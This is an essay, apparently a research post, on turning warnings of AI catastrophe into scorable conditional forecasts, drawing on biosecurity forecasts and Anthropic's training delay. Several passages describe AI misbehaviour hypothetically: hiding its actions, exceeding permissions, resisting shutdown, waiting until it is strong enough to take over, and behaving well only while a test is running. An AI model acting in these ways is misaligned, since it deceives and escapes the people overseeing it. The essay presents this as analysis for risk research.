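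It is a fair point against confident optimism, but it adds no support for the warning. If neither side has made risky predictions, an observer has little reason to change their initial view. Kraus takes roughly this position. He thinks that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned system could seize power, and that it is far too early for sceptics to claim they were right.

The remaining reply is that some dangers can't be tested early. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a space probe, whose defects often show up only after launch. This is a sensible answer to the demand for a full test, which nobody can safely run, but a weaker one to the demand for partial tests. Before launch, engineers can test a probe's batteries in the cold and its frame under vibration, even though they can't try out the probe near Mars.

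How much partial tests reveal depends on whether AI will become dangerous suddenly or gradually. Barnett and colleagues expect it to happen gradually, and say language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept patching the problems it found. Kraus says Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too powerful to stop.

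Suppose the warner expects each new generation of models to have a 10 per cent chance of breaking the alignment methods that worked on the last one, and the critic puts the chance at 1 per cent. Ten generations without a break would favour the critic by 0.99¹⁰/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.6 to 1. If the warner instead expects trouble only when AI becomes able to take over, both sides predicted all ten successes, so the successes are not evidence for either. This second position is consistent, but the warner's confidence then has to come entirely from theory.

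A lack of tests is also a poor reason to be nearly certain. The warning depends on at least two claims: that a superintelligence built this way would be misaligned, and that it would then succeed in killing everyone. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of the first, and 90 per cent sure of the second if the first is true, should be only 81 per cent sure of the catastrophe. To reach 99 per cent, they would have to be about 99.5 per cent sure of each claim, without having been able to test either.

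### A condition that someone could measure

Conditional warnings are easier to score when the condition is a test result, as forecasts of biological risk show. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their estimates of this risk, both overall and on the assumption that AI had reached various capabilities.

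| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a test of fixing problems in virology experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies guard against misuse and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen orders | 0.4% |

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But the institute ran the test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The timing forecasts can therefore be scored now, and most will score poorly.

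The condition of the 1.5 per cent forecast also appears to hold, though this is open to dispute. In the institute's newsletter, the forecast applies if someone performed the test in the first quarter of 2026. In its memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, it applies if AI achieved the results in that quarter. Someone could object that o3 achieved them nearly a year too early, which gave both criminals and governments more time to prepare. This dispute is much smaller than one over whether a system is superintelligent, and the judges could settle it before 2028.

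The 1.5 per cent forecast can be scored like any other at the end of 2028, but one year will provide very little evidence about its accuracy unless the epidemic happens. An epidemic would favour 1.5 per cent over a forecast of 0.3 per cent by 5 to 1, while a year without one would favour the lower figure by only 1.012 to 1 (0.997/0.985). It would take about 133 years without an epidemic, at constant risk, to offset the evidence from a single epidemic.

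Nobody will be able to score the claim that the capability made an epidemic five times as likely, because that would require knowing what would have happened in 2028 if AI had not matched the virologists. The influenza forecasts are also untested so far, and the 0.4 per cent figure applies only if both the capability and the safeguards are in place.

The institute's next survey makes the 1.5 per cent figure look doubtful. After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a different panel of 77 forecasters and experts a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Taken at face value, the first panel's forecast implied an answer near 1.5 per cent. The median was 0.3 per cent, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths. The second panel may simply have been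 less worried from the start. Or the first panel may have assumed, although the question didn't mention it, that an AI able to match virologists on a test would also be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives the full results of a trial by the nonprofit Active Site that directly tested AI help with laboratory work. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts of how many novices would finish the three main tasks.

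| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the AI models of mid-2025 gave no clear help. When 65 of the forecasters saw the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

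This scorable step made the forecasters commit to a prediction. The result arrived within months, and many of them changed their minds. They also said in advance what kind of result would worry them. If a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7 per cent.

But predicting the trial well is limited evidence that someone can predict the outbreak well. Before they saw the results, the 15 people who predicted the trial best put the outbreak risk at 0.18 per cent, not far from everyone else's 0.3 per cent. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent. The trial tested whether AI helps novices in a laboratory, and the forecasters disagreed about much else, such as how many people would try to cause an epidemic.

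### When developers act on a warning

AI companies can also change the condition before anyone tests it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

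Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, and that the right choices can make it very small. If he is right, each precaution makes the eventual system less like the one in the warning. Suppose Anthropic then builds a superintelligence and nothing goes wrong. Yudkowsky could say that the extra safety work had changed the techniques he warned about, Amodei could say that it had prevented a disaster, and Barnett could say that it was never needed, so all three would have expected the same result.

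A six-week delay doesn't give Yudkowsky much of an excuse, because a model trained in January with better security still uses techniques very much like current ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which might change the techniques enough to void the warning.

Amodei's own claim is also a conditional forecast, and its condition, "the right choices", is as vague as "adequate alignment". After a disaster, anyone could say that the developers must have chosen wrongly. To make his claim testable, Amodei would have to list the right choices before the outcome is known and say how small "very small" is.

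### A version that somebody could score

The table below rewrites the warning as a question for a forecasting platform. The particular numbers are only suggestions.

| Part of the question | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | By the end of 2030, an AI system beats the best human specialists in at least 18 of 20 fields, including AI research and long-term planning, on tasks that the judges sealed in advance |
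| Alignment test | Outside evaluators give the system 1,000 chances to gain something by hiding its actions, exceeding its permissions or resisting shutdown; it fails if it does so more than once |
| Outcome | An AI system that reached the threshold acts against its developer's instructions and either kills at least 100,000 people or keeps running for 30 days after the developer tries to shut it down |
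| Period | Two years from the day the system reaches the threshold |
| Judge | Five named people: two whom the warners choose, two whom the critics choose, and one whom those four choose |
| Disputes | Each judge records a probability that the system reached the threshold, using only evidence from before any catastrophe; the average becomes the weight of the score, and nobody can revise it later |

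Each forecaster would give two probabilities of the outcome, one for a system that fails the alignment test and one for a system that passes. Forecasters would not have to agree on whether the test is any good. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how three familiar positions might differ.

| | If the system fails | If the system passes |
|---|---|---|
| Warner who thinks no existing test can be trusted | 0.9 | 0.8 |
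| Developer who trusts careful testing | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Critic who thinks the danger is small | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If a system passes the test and two years go by without incident, the warner gets a Brier penalty of 0.64, while the developer and the critic get almost none. That result would count heavily against the warner, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the developer and the critic. Only deploying a system that failed the test could do that, and a careful developer would try to avoid it.

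Every part of the question involves a compromise. A simpler capability threshold would be the amount of computation used in training, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to limit by tracking AI chips. Computation is easier to measure than intelligence, but the paper acknowledges that new development methods could make its limits less effective. The judges could also wait for scientists to agree that developers can build a superintelligence safely. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Mowshowitz discusses in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, asks for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on this. Such a consensus wouldn't depend on whether people later survived, but someone would still have to decide which scientists count and how many must agree.

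The rewritten question also leaves out much of what Yudkowsky and Soares are warning about. Their claim covers anyone, anywhere, but the judges can only examine systems they know about, so a secret project could cause the catastrophe without being tested. The two-year limit also misses cases, because a superintelligence might cooperate for longer than that, until it was sure of winning. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons that wait until they are fully grown and "then roast you". A system clever enough to wait might also recognise the alignment test and behave well during it.

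The biggest problem is that nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Suppose a warner thinks that, within two years of a system reaching the threshold, there is an 80 per cent chance that everyone dies, a 10 per cent chance of a smaller disaster that meets the definition, and a 10 per cent chance of neither. The honest forecast of a disaster is 0.9. But someone would be left to keep score only in the last two cases, which are equally likely, so the warner would expect the best score from reporting 0.5. The platform could instead ask how likely a disaster is if anyone survives to judge it. Then 0.5 would be the honest answer, but readers could no longer learn from it that the warner expects everyone to die.

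Yudkowsky and Soares are also calling for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. If governments adopt one and it works, no system will reach the threshold and both forecasts will be void.
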